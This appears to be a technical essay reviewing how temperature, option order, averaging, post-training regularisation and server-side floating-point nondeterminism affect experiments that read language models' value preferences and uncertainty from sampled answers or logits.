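Whether a choice set passes can depend on the temperature, T. In the invented example below, a model at T = 1 prefers x to y with probability 0.90, y to z with probability 0.90, and x to z with probability 0.70. Dividing the logit gaps by T gives the other rows.

| Temperature | x over y | y over z | x over z | One ranking, 50% | One ranking, 90% | Mixture |
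|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 | pass | fail | pass |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | pass | fail | fail |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | pass | pass | fail |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | pass | pass | pass |

The 50% test gives the same result at every temperature because temperature never changes which of two answers is more likely. Lowering the temperature can change the result of the 90% test. The weakest preference in the table rises from 0.70 at temperature 1 to 0.97 at 0.25, passing 0.9 at about 0.39. Barring exact ties, all 36 sets that fit one ranking at the 50% level would also fit it at the 90% level if the temperature were low enough.

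Sampling temperature can change how the models compare. GPT-5.2 passed the 50% test on ten of its twelve sets and the 90% test on six. DeepSeek passed the 50% test on nine but the 90% test on none. Wasson and colleagues describe DeepSeek as following its rankings weakly, which is accurate at temperature one, but at a lower temperature it could look as decisive as GPT-5.2.

The result of the mixture test also depends on temperature. For the options in the table, a mixture requires the probability of x over z to be at least the sum of the other two probabilities minus one. This minimum is 0.80 at temperature one and 0.50 at temperature two. At a very high temperature, all 60 sets would pass, because every probability approaches 50% and an equal mixture of all the rankings reproduces that. Under greedy decoding, the 36 sets with one ranking would pass and the other 24 would fail. The count of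 13 therefore applies only to temperature one.

Testing whether the logit gaps between options add up would avoid the problem. They would add up if each option had one fixed value. In the table, the gaps for x over y and y over z are 2.2 logits each at temperature one, so the gap for x over z should be 4.4 logits, but it's only 0.85. Temperature divides all three gaps by the same number, so the proportional mismatch is the same at any setting. Wasson and colleagues have published their log-probabilities, which are enough to run this test on the 60 sets.

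### Reversed presentations and averaged answers

Wasson and colleagues presented every pair in two orders, so that the situation labelled 1 in one version was labelled 2 in the other. This gives 30 comparisons between sets that differ only in presentation. The ranking or the list of circular triples changed in 26 of them. In eight comparisons, the set passed the 50% test in one order but not the other.

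Some rankings changed drastically when the order was reversed. In Grok's fourth set, with the original order, Grok ranked deliberately running over a squirrel as the worst act and sponsoring a bake sale for a rival team as the least bad. With the order reversed, it ranked cancelling a blind date on sight as the worst and running over the squirrel as the second least bad.

In three of the 30 comparisons, one each from Grok, Gemini and Llama, swapping the order of the situations reversed 20 of the 21 preferences. A model that always picked the first situation would produce this result if the experimenters had listed the principles in a consistent order. Such a model would also appear to rank the principles perfectly in each order, so passing the 50% test in one order is weak evidence that a model ranks values at all. A failure to relabel some answers after the swap would produce the same reversal.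 The published probabilities should show which explanation is right. GPT-5.2 was more stable, with the same results in both orders at three of the six severity levels.

When each model's twelve sets were averaged, four of the five models passed both the 50% test and the mixture test. The four rankings were nearly identical, with physical harm always the worst and disloyalty always the least bad. Gemini's average passed the mixture test, although none of its twelve individual sets did.

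Averaging makes the mixture test easier to pass. The average of several mixtures is always another mixture, and averaging answers that point in opposite directions pulls the probabilities towards 50%, much as a higher temperature does. Averaging can make the 50% test either easier or harder to pass. Suppose one set has probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 for x over y, y over z and x over z, and another has 0.2, 0.9 and 0. Each set fits a ranking, but their averages of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45 form a circle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x.

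Wasson and colleagues call the shared ranking an artefact and report that it matches none of the individual sets, but GPT-5.2's average ranking is identical to its ranking at the fourth severity level in both orders. The shared ranking also has some basis in the individual sets. Physical harm came first or second in 28 of the 36 rankings, and disrespect for authority and disloyalty filled the bottom two places in 20. Human raters had judged the physical-harm situations more severe than the disloyal ones at every level, so the models may have been ranking severity. The average seems to reflect a real but loose tendency, so using it to predict the answer to a particular question would be misleading.

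### Stable order, unstable strength

Buchanan and Foster found more consistency in how twelve models chose between investment portfolios. Every model preferred a portfolio with a higher expected return and a lower risk. Preferences among three portfolios were consistent in 96% to 100% of the relevant cases for the open-weight models and 86% to 100% for the closed ones. This is close to the 98% of triples without a circle in the moral dilemmas. Buchanan and Foster had first removed the effect of presentation order by averaging the logit gaps over both orders, which may be why they found so little instability in the models' rankings.

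They also ran a test that resembles a graded dilemma, changing one portfolio in steps from worse than a reference portfolio to better. For every model with a usable result, the logit gap crossed zero at least once. This shows that a midpoint exists, but the test is easy to pass, because the first and last portfolios were chosen to be on opposite sides of the reference, and a gap that crossed zero three times would also have passed.

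The strength of the preferences was much less stable. When options A and B were the same portfolio, most models strongly favoured one label. Adding a third, plainly worse portfolio also changed the odds between the other two, sometimes by a lot. Buchanan and Foster score this effect on an index where 1 means no change. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 0.122, and Llama 3.1 8B had the best result, at 0.920.

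The index depends on temperature and on the overall size of a model's logits. The two scores imply that adding the irrelevant portfolio typically caused a change of about 2.7 logits in Gemma and 0.16 in Llama. An extra percentage point of expected return adds 1.48 logits in Gemma but only 0.039 in Llama, so adding the portfolio had about the same effect as 1.8 extra points of return in Gemma and 4.1 in Llama. By this measure, the portfolio affected Llama more than Gemma, and Llama scores well on the index largely because all its preferences are weak. These conversions are rough because they start from averages.

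The same calculation makes the label bias look more important. Buchanan and Foster argue that the bias has no economic consequence, since both labels lead to the same portfolio. That is true when the portfolios are identical, but their correction assumes that the bias adds the same amount to the gap when the portfolios differ. Llama's bias of about 0.33 logits would then have the same effect as a difference of roughly 8.5 percentage points in expected return, in an experiment where returns ranged from 2% to 18%.

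Buchanan and Foster propose that logits are utilities. The Gumbel equivalence supports this, since it gives logits the same role as the fixed part of an option's value. For the open-weight models, expected return and risk explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the logit gaps. Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B towards chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices then closely matched those levels.

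However, the equivalence holds for any tokens. A model completing "The capital of France is" gives "Paris" a higher logit than "Lyon", and nobody would call that a preference for Paris. A utility should belong to the option itself, so relabelling the option or adding a worse alternative shouldn't change it. Buchanan and Foster accept that this has to be tested, and their results only partly support the proposal. The sign of a gap, once corrected for order, is a fairly good guide to which option a model favours, but its size seems to depend on both the option and the prompt.

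For a graded dilemma, a new prompt that multiplied every gap by the same number would change only the slope, and one that added a constant to every gap would move only the midpoint. The index combines both changes. Plotting the gaps with the third option against the gaps without it would separate them, because multiplying would change the steepness of the line and adding a constant would shift it up or down.

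Sampled answers suggest that midpoints move when the context changes. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between outcomes as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of outcomes stayed the same, but exchange rates between them changed by a median factor of 2.47. A change of that size would turn eight people per confidence into about 20, or about three. In the team's comparisons, context had a much larger effect than paraphrasing or temperature. Some of the change may come from the models writing what they expect a vlogger or a student to say, which wouldn't necessarily mean their own preferences had changed.

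### Answers that direct reading can't reach

Many closed models still give partial access to their answer probabilities. Wasson and colleagues obtained log-probabilities for GPT-5.2, Gemini and Grok, but had to leave out the Claude models because Anthropic doesn't provide log-probabilities. Providers that do may return only the most likely tokens, such as the top five for GPT-5.2. The missing tokens mattered little in this experiment because the two answer labels held nearly all the probability. At the far ends of a choice curve, though, the less likely answer could drop off the list, and the experimenter would then know which answer the model favoured but not by how much.

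Reasoning is a more serious obstacle. Wasson and colleagues turned it off in every model because they couldn't extract the answer probabilities after a model had reasoned, and they note that models allowed to elaborate before answering sometimes reach different conclusions. With an open-weight model, an experimenter can read the logits at the end of a reasoning trace, but the trace may already have determined the answer, so a reading of 99% for "break" would describe only that trace. To find the model's overall probability of answering "break", the experimenter would have to sample many traces and average the readings, which brings back much of the sampling error that reading the probabilities directly was meant to avoid.

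Closed models don't always reason when asked to. In Huang's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning tokens on 99% of calls at its low-effort setting, and GPT-5.6 Luna produced none on about 60%. Experimenters who compare snap answers with reasoned ones should record how many reasoning tokens each reply used, because the answers they count as reasoned may also be snap answers.

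## Whether sampling at temperature one shows a model's own uncertainty

Suppose a model at temperature one answers "break" 60% of the time and "keep" 40%, as the model in the running example would with just under ten people at risk. Reading the answer probabilities directly would confirm this split, but the split could still mean at least four things.

| Meaning | What the 60% would stand for | What should change the split |
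|---|---|---|
| Indifference | The two options are about equally good, so either will do | A small improvement to one option |
| Indecision | The model has no settled way of comparing the two values | A large improvement, or permission not to choose |
| Uncertainty | One option is right, and the model gives "break" a 60% chance of being that option | Arguments or evidence about which option is right |
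| Disagreement | 60% of the people whose writing the model learned from would break the confidence | Information about who is speaking |

Disagreement would be a fact about the training text, unlike the other three, which would be facts about the model. People who speak of a model's "own uncertainty" usually mean the third row.

### Log loss and the case for temperature one

The best argument for reading temperature-one answers as uncertainty comes from how developers train a base model, meaning a model that has only learned to predict the next token. For each prediction, the training software computes the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that a certain passage continues with "break" in 60% of documents and with "keep" in 40%. If the model gives "break" a probability of q, its average loss is

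L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The average loss is lowest where 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.6 and a loss of 0.673. Exaggerating to 0.9 raises the loss to 0.984, and hedging at 0.5 raises it to 0.693. Statisticians call a score "strictly proper" if reporting the true probabilities gives a better average result than reporting anything else. Log loss is strictly proper, but accuracy isn't, because a model judged only on its top guess gets the same score whether it reports 0.6 or 0.99.

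The training loss is computed from logits that haven't been divided by a temperature, which is equivalent to using temperature one. Sampling at temperature one therefore draws from the same probabilities that training adjusted. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, matching their frequencies in the training data, then using T = 0.5 would raise the 60% to 69% and the average loss from 0.673 to 0.692.

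Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended this argument from single tokens to the meanings of whole answers. They tested whether models are calibrated, meaning that among the questions on which a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, that answer is correct in 70% of cases. If it were correct in only 60%, lowering the model's confidence on those questions would reduce the log loss, and training should find such an easy improvement. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvements of this kind remain. They assume that training finds these improvements, which is plausible only when the network can predict the distribution of its answers before writing its first word.

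Their experiments support the argument. They sampled 50 answers to each trivia and mathematics question at temperature one, from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models that answered without reasoning were well calibrated, including the smallest.

### What the learned probabilities are about

Log loss rewards a model for predicting text. If 60% of writers would reveal a secret, the best prediction is 0.6, even if every writer is certain and even if the majority is wrong. For a base model, then, the best supported reading is that variation between samples reflects disagreement among writers.

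On factual questions, predicting the text well can mean answering correctly. The prompts that Nakkiran and colleagues used began with five answered examples, and if the first five answers in a quiz are correct, the sixth probably will be too. If the same model were continuing a forum thread full of a popular misconception, the misconception would be the better prediction. To write a similar prompt with solved dilemmas as the examples, someone would first have to decide which solutions are correct.

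Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, discuss the difficulty of converting a language model's token probabilities into credences, which are degrees of belief in propositions such as "David Fincher directed *Fight Club*". The probability of "Yes" is not enough, because "sure" and "absolutely" mean the same thing. Adding up the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens is also inadequate, because some probability goes to irrelevant tokens like "triangle". Dividing that sum by the total for affirmative and negative tokens excludes the irrelevant ones, but it also excludes "probably" and "unsure", which do express an attitude to the proposition. If "Yes" has 70% and "probably" has 12%, there is no obvious way to combine the two into one degree of belief.

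When a dilemma permits only "keep" or "break" as an answer, any probability that a model would otherwise have put on "unsure" goes to those two answers instead. If the sampled answers then split 60/40, the split doesn't show that this happened.

### A temperature built into the weights

Almost all the models in the experiments on values have also gone through post-training. In a common form of it, the model writes replies, a scoring program gives each reply a reward, and the training software adjusts the weights to raise the average reward. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically a copy of the model saved before this stage. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) works through the mathematics. For a given prompt, let π(y) be the model's probability of writing reply y, π₀(y) the reference model's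 probability, and R(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

The second sum is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and β sets the price of diverging. The probabilities must also add up to one, which brings in a constant λ. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

R(y) − β(ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

and therefore

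ln π(y) = ln π₀(y) + R(y)/β + constant

The constant is the same for every reply, so subtracting the equation for "keep" from the equation for "break" removes it:

log odds of "break" = reference log odds + (R(break) − R(keep))/β

Suppose the reference model is evenly split and "break" earns 0.5 more reward. With β = 0.5, the log odds are 1, and the trained model answers "break" 73% of the time at temperature one. With β = 0.1, the log odds are 5, and it answers "break" 99% of the time at the same temperature. Only β differs between the two models.

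The developer's β therefore acts like a temperature built into the weights. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls β "the temperature". *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know the same formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. Only the size of the reward relative to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

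Unlike sampling temperature, β can move the midpoint of a choice curve. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) distinguishes tempering a reference model, which rescales all its log-probabilities, from tilting it towards the reward. Sampling temperature rescales the whole gap, but β changes only the tilt. Suppose the reference model's gap grows by 0.5 logits per doubling and crosses zero at 2 people, while the reward difference grows by 0.1 per doubling and crosses zero at 16 people.

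| β | Slope at temperature one | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 people |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 8 people |
| 0.02 | 5.5 | 13.2 people |

The middle row shows the model from the running example. Its exchange rate of eight people per confidence is a compromise between the text it first learned from and the rewards it later received, and β sets how much weight each gets.

Post-training can also make a model give the same answer almost every time when human raters are divided. Developers often fit the scoring program to raters' choices, so that the reward difference between two replies equals the log odds that raters prefer one to the other. If 60% of raters prefer "break", the reward difference is 0.405. With an evenly split reference model and β = 0.1, the trained model then answers "break" 98% of the time. That figure doesn't measure the model's confidence or the agreement among raters.

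The formula describes the endpoint of training, which real runs may not reach. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when the network can't represent the target distribution exactly, a small β tends to make it put nearly all its probability on a few acceptable replies. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this tendency to the goal of maximising average reward and treats the penalty as only counteracting it. Without the penalty, even a tiny difference in reward would favour giving the same answer every time. If a model gives nearly the same answer every time at temperature one, that may therefore reflect how long and how intensively its developer trained it.

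### Keeling and Street's argument from temperature

One common way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the same question 100 times and count the answers. Keeling and Street object that if a model has credences, they must be encoded in its weights, but the user chooses the temperature. The same weights give different shares of answers at different temperatures, so the shares can't be a reliable sign of the credences.

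Keeling and Street then reply to their own objection. The temperature used in training, which is usually 1, may not be arbitrary, and for the same reason the experimenter should set top-p to 1. They accept that these settings deal with the distortion, but they still see no positive reason to think that the shares of answers track credences.

The objection is weaker than it might seem, because answer shares sampled at a known temperature still carry information about the model. For example, an experimenter who knows that the temperature was 0.5 can convert the shares of two one-token answers back to temperature one. The objection does show that a share can't be interpreted unless the temperature is reported. It is also stronger for models that reason before answering, because their shares can't be converted this way.

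The reply works better for base models than for post-trained ones, because base models are trained with log loss, which scores their probabilities at temperature one. For the two post-trained models above, temperature one gives 99% and 73%, and the first would need a sampling temperature of 5 to match the second. The two models had learned the same things about the dilemma, but the first was trained with a smaller β, which the developer may have picked only to keep the model's writing from deteriorating. It is still consistent to say that the smaller β made the first model more confident. Using raw logits leaves the same problem because they already include the division by β.

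Always sampling at temperature one is still worthwhile because it lets researchers compare their results, but it doesn't make the share of answers a measure of the model's degree of belief. Temperature one doesn't even fix the amount of spread for a single set of weights. In Huang's experiment, switching on reasoning made the choice curve about twice as steep at the same temperature.

### Calibration after post-training

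For questions with known answers, researchers can check whether the shares still match the model's accuracy after post-training, and often they don't. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the same Mistral model: the base model, one trained further on example conversations, still using log loss, and one that then also went through direct preference optimisation. This last method makes the replies that raters preferred more likely relative to the ones they rejected. The first two versions were fairly well calibrated, but the third was not. Across the post-trained models in the study, the usual error was overconfidence, as one would expect with a small β.

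Rewards for correct answers can have a similar effect. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) points out that when the reward depends only on correctness, a confident wrong guess is penalized no more than declining to answer. It proposes an additional reward that is higher when correct answers agree with the model's other answers to the same question and when wrong ones disagree. If this works, agreement between samples becomes a good guide to accuracy because the developer trained the model for that.

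When base models reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often led by only a modest margin, so the models were underconfident. Disagreement among answers sampled after reasoning therefore doesn't show that the most common answer is doubtful.

The wording of a prompt also affects a model's answers. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and found that the base version was well calibrated on individual paraphrases. The chat version's answers depended more on which paraphrase it was given, so part of the variation in its answers came from the prompt's wording.

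Engineers who need usable confidence scores don't rely on temperature one. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) studies models that answer questions about the internal activity of another model. One of its methods samples 20 answers to each question and uses the share of the most common answer as the confidence. Choosing the sampling temperature for this method requires questions with known answers. That step would be unnecessary if temperature one always showed the right amount of doubt.

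### Why calibration doesn't carry over to dilemmas

The temperature at which a model is calibrated on trivia may not be the right one for dilemmas about values. In the β formula, the distortion depends on the reward differences, and a developer may have rewarded firm answers about ethics much more strongly than firm answers about geography. A temperature of 2 could then be right for trivia but far too low for dilemmas.

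The researcher also can't calibrate on the dilemmas themselves, because calibration compares confidence with correctness. Treating the majority view of human respondents or the view of a panel of philosophers as correct would only measure how well the model predicts that group's opinion. Even a researcher who believes that moral questions have correct answers has to obtain those answers independently, and without that belief there is nothing to compare the model's confidence with.

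Even where calibration applies, it is an incomplete test. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. Such a model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. They also point out that a model calibrated on a whole set of questions may be miscalibrated on a particular topic within it.

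Counting answers to measure a model's credences relies on what Matta and colleagues call "sampling faithfulness", the assumption that at the chosen temperature, the share of each answer equals the model's credence in it. If the assumption holds and the credences are coherent, the shares must obey the rules of probability. They tested this with two-step questions. Someone who can answer the whole question correctly can also answer the second step when given the answer to the first, so confidence in the second step should be at least as high as confidence in the whole question. For Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, with 16 answers per question, confidence in the second step was lower on 31% of the questions.

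Some of those violations may come from chance. If a model's true confidence were 70% in both cases, random variation in 16 answers would make the second step look harder about 42% of the time. Temperature could also have affected a second test, which compared confidence in a whole question with the product of the confidences in its steps, because the team sampled at T = 0.5. Suppose a model at temperature one gives 70% to each of two independent yes-or-no claims and 49% to their conjunction, as the product rule requires. At T = 0.5, each claim gets 84% and the conjunction gets 48%, but the product rule would require 71%. Probabilities that are coherent at temperature one can therefore look incoherent at another temperature.

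This suggests a way to test temperature one without an answer key. An experimenter could ask a model how likely breaking the confidence is to be right in one dilemma, in another, and in both, then find the temperature at which the answers come closest to obeying the rules of probability. If temperature one did best across many models and topics, there would be a reason beyond convention to treat it as special. But coherence is only a minimum requirement, since a person can be coherent about a view they just copied from someone else.

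### Stated probabilities and sampled answers

Another approach is to ask the model for a probability and compare it with how often the model gives each answer when sampled. Prompts that ask for confidence usually define it as the chance that an answer is correct, as *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) does, so they fit dilemmas poorly. The most relevant comparisons use opinion surveys, which have no correct answers.

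Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked models to answer survey questions as a typical member of some group, such as Democrats or respondents from Mongolia. They measured the probability the models gave each answer letter, and separately asked the same models to state the percentage of the group that would choose each option. Averaged over three models, the two methods gave different most likely answers for 37% of World Values Survey questions.

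The answer probabilities were also much less spread out than the stated percentages. Liu and colleagues measured spread with normalised entropy, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely. Across six models and three sets of survey questions, it averaged 0.32 for the answer probabilities, 0.85 for the stated percentages and 0.75 for the human respondents. On a question with two options, those values would correspond to splits of about 94/6, 72/28 and 79/21.

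The instructions may explain some of this gap, because a model asked to answer as a typical respondent has good reason to give the most common answer every time. But its top answer should then match the top answer in its own stated percentages, and it often doesn't. These results therefore count against the disagreement reading for post-trained models, because their answer probabilities are far less divided than the opinions of the people they imitate. They are weaker evidence about uncertainty, since the stated percentages describe other people's opinions.

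Models' own sampling also fails to reproduce a probability stated in the prompt. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six models to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. When the two probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 31B chose the likelier letter in all 23,040 of its immediate answers, across several temperatures. Reasoning made the models' choices even more predictable. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which always reasoned, never chose the less likely letter. When Foster gave the models access to a random-number generator, they could follow the instruction, and Gemma's average error fell from 17.6 percentage points to 0.9.

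In one version of a matching game in Foster's work, the payoffs gave the row player no reason to prefer either action. With reasoning on, Gemma chose whichever action came first in all 1,440 replies. In some replies to other versions, the model calculated that the best strategy was to randomise, then argued for a single action anyway because the prompt asked for one. Unanimous answers are therefore compatible with indifference, and a high temperature can produce divided answers even when a model has a firm preference.

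Experiments that compare divided answers with stated indecision in moral dilemmas are hard to find. In the kidney study, models went against their usual choice far less often than the human participants did. But the study forced a choice, so it can't show how often a model would have declined to choose if it could.

### Beliefs that work through a threshold

If both kinds of error are equally bad, a sensible decision-maker who thinks breaking a confidence is 60% likely to be right would break it every time. That choice is right 60% of the time on average, while breaking it in only 60% of cases is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Reading a 60/40 split in a model's answers as a 60% belief assumes that the model uses the second, less accurate strategy.

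Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how models' choices relate to their beliefs. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case they posed 16 questions at temperature one, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then fitted a single number z to each case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and checked whether it predicted answers that they had left out of the fit. In one version of their model, the log odds of acting are

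a + k(logit z − logit τ)

Here "logit" means log odds, τ is the belief at which acting becomes worthwhile, a is a constant lean towards acting, and k is the steepness. (Smolin and Wilder write k as β, but it has nothing to do with the penalty in post-training.)

Sampling faithfulness is the special case in which a = 0, k = 1 and τ = 0.5, so a model with 60% belief in an answer gives that answer 60% of the time. If k were 10, it would give that answer 98% of the time. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models had gradual, noisy curves, while the most capable ones came closer to switching at a threshold. For those capable models, one number per case also predicted held-out answers well, explaining roughly 60% to 90% of the variation. The probabilities these models stated in words measured that number fairly well.

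This is the best evidence so far that talking about a model's uncertainty can be useful, but it also counts against inferring that uncertainty from the spread in answers. In capable models, a belief seems to determine which side of the threshold an answer falls on. In a graded dilemma, uncertainty about what is right would then affect the midpoint, and the slope would mostly reflect k and the temperature.

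All three areas that Smolin and Wilder studied have facts to be uncertain about, and a model may have nothing comparable for values. They also found that a model's beliefs changed substantially as it reasoned, so "the model's own uncertainty" could refer to the weights before any reasoning or to the model's state partway through a particular conversation. Keeling and Street consider it unsettled whether language models have credences at all, meaning mental states that help cause behaviour. Smolin and Wilder need only a weaker sense, in which a belief is whatever single number predicts behaviour well.

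### A result that would support the uncertainty reading

Their method could be adapted to dilemmas. An experimenter would give a model several hundred dilemmas about whether to break a confidence and record its answer probabilities at temperature one, averaged over both option orders. The experimenter would also ask the model how likely it is that breaking the confidence is right, and pose versions in which one mistake is worse than the other. For example, if wrongly breaking a confidence is three times as bad as wrongly keeping it, the model should break it only when it believes that doing so is more than 75% likely to be right.

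The view that sampling at temperature one shows a model's own uncertainty would gain support if one number per dilemma, estimated from the model's stated probabilities and weighted decisions, predicted how often it gives each answer at that temperature in new dilemmas. The steepness of this relationship should be close to one. The number should also stay the same when the wording changes and move when the model reads a relevant argument. If the steepness were well above one, the model might still have a consistent degree of belief, but its sampled answers would exaggerate it.

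To rule out disagreement among people as the explanation, the experimenter could also ask the model what percentage of people would break the confidence, and focus on dilemmas where that percentage differs from the model's stated chance that breaking it is right. If sampling at temperature one shows the model's own uncertainty, the share of samples that break the confidence should follow the stated chance. Offering "I can't decide" as a third answer would help separate uncertainty from indecision, particularly if the model often chose it in dilemmas where it had also said that breaking the confidence was very likely right.

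The most direct test would train two copies of an open-weight model on the same rewards with different values of β. If the temperature-one shares rose from 73% to 99% while the stated probabilities and the weighted decisions stayed the same, the extra decisiveness would come from the training penalty rather than from greater confidence about what is right. If all three measures moved together, β would have changed something that behaves like a belief. That result would support the uncertainty reading, because the measures could easily have diverged.

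## Why answers still vary at temperature zero

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, yet the same question often gets different answers, as the kidney study and the insider-trading sweep by Libert and colleagues both showed. On a real server, a model's logits can change slightly from one call to the next, although the algebra so far has treated them as fixed.

### Rounding and the order of addition

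Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The computer rounds each sum to fit, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which the machine rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 is 1008, which rounds to 1010.

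Real formats use binary digits. After the leading digit, FP32 stores 23 of them, FP16 stores 10, and BF16, a common choice for running language models, stores only 7. In BF16, neighbouring numbers are 0.0625 apart between 8 and 16, and 0.125 apart between 16 and 32, so a logit of 20.05 would be rounded to 20. Each logit comes from a very long series of additions, and doing them in a different order can change the result by one or more of these gaps.

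### Other people's requests

Language models usually run on GPUs, processors with many cores that work in parallel. The operations that produce a model's logits normally don't depend on which core finishes first, and repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same digits every time. Horace He makes these points in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) to argue against a popular explanation for the variation, that a GPU adds up partial results in whatever order its cores finish.

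According to Thinking Machines Lab, the main cause is variation in batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums on its own. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits a single sum across several cores and then combines the parts, which changes the order of the additions. The same batch always gives the same logits, but users can't see how busy the server is, so the changes look random to them.

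To measure the effect, the lab gave Alibaba's Qwen3 235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

The lab's fix makes the order of addition the same at every batch size. For example, when a model combines information from 1,000 earlier tokens, the usual software divides them into as many equal parts as it needs to keep the cores busy, such as four parts of 250. The modified software always uses parts of 256, which gives three full parts and one of 232, however busy the server is. With this and similar changes, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests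 rose from 26 to 42 seconds.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, adopted the fix. In 50 trials per test, one set of prompts produced up to 18 different outputs in the normal mode and only one in the deterministic mode. The deterministic mode was about 34% slower on average. This second team's success in removing the variation is strong evidence that the order of addition causes it.

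### How often a token changes

Under greedy decoding, a small shift in the logits changes the chosen token only if it reverses the order of the top two tokens. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran the same texts through Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model, first one at a time and then in batches of 32, and recorded how far the gap between the top two logits moved at each of 32,640 steps.

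| Number format | Standard deviation of the change in the gap | Size exceeded once in 1,000 steps | Steps where the top token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.084 | 0.375 | 320 |
| FP16 | 0.011 | 0.047 | 45 |
| FP32 | 0.00001 | 0.00006 | 0 |

The disturbance is eight times as large in BF16 as in FP16, which matches BF16's three fewer binary digits of precision. In another FP16 run, the top token changed at 62 steps, and each time the original gap between the top two tokens was below 0.05 logits. Only 4.3% of all steps had a gap that small. As a control, running every text alone a second time changed nothing.

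Larger models have similar rates. *MarginGate* (2026) tested five models on mathematics and programming problems and found that a different batch size changed the token at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps. Higher precision reduces the rate but doesn't bring it to zero. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), about 1% of positions were within 0.1 logits of a tie, and about one in 10,000 were within 0.001, so each tenfold increase in precision should make these changes about ten times rarer.

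Hardware also matters. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four open-weight models on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. With greedy decoding in BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups. In FP32 it didn't vary. In one example, the model's probabilities for the next word were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have" on one set-up, but about 46.6% for each on another. Those figures imply that the gap between the two words' logits shrank from 0.125 to almost zero, a change of a single BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32.

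Studies differ on which batch sizes produce the most variation. Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller batches. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found more with larger ones, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no difference between batch sizes of 2 and 64. The studies used different models, software and measures, so an experimenter shouldn't assume any particular batch size will keep variation low.

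### Flips near the midpoint

In a graded dilemma with one-token answers, the two options are nearly tied only around the midpoint, so the flips should cluster there. Suppose that in the running example the server adds a disturbance to the gap that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 logits. This figure is invented, but it falls between the measured values for BF16 and FP16. Greedy decoding returns "break" whenever the disturbed gap is above zero, so

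P(break) = Φ(1.5(x − 3)/0.05)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. The 25% and 75% points are 0.674 standard deviations either side of the middle, so the distance between them is 2 × 0.674 × 0.05/1.5, or 0.045 doublings. Under sampling at temperature one, the same distance is 1.46 doublings. The server has turned the perfect step of greedy decoding into a very steep curve that rises between about 7.9 and 8.1 people.

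Among whole numbers of people, only n = 8 would then give mixed answers, and a logistic fit would still have no finite slope. If the stakes were money, varied in tiny steps, the fit would give a slope of about 49 logits per doubling. But this slope would depend on the size of the server's disturbance. Running the same model in a format with an eighth of the disturbance would raise the fitted slope to about 390, while the true slope would still be 1.5 logits per doubling.

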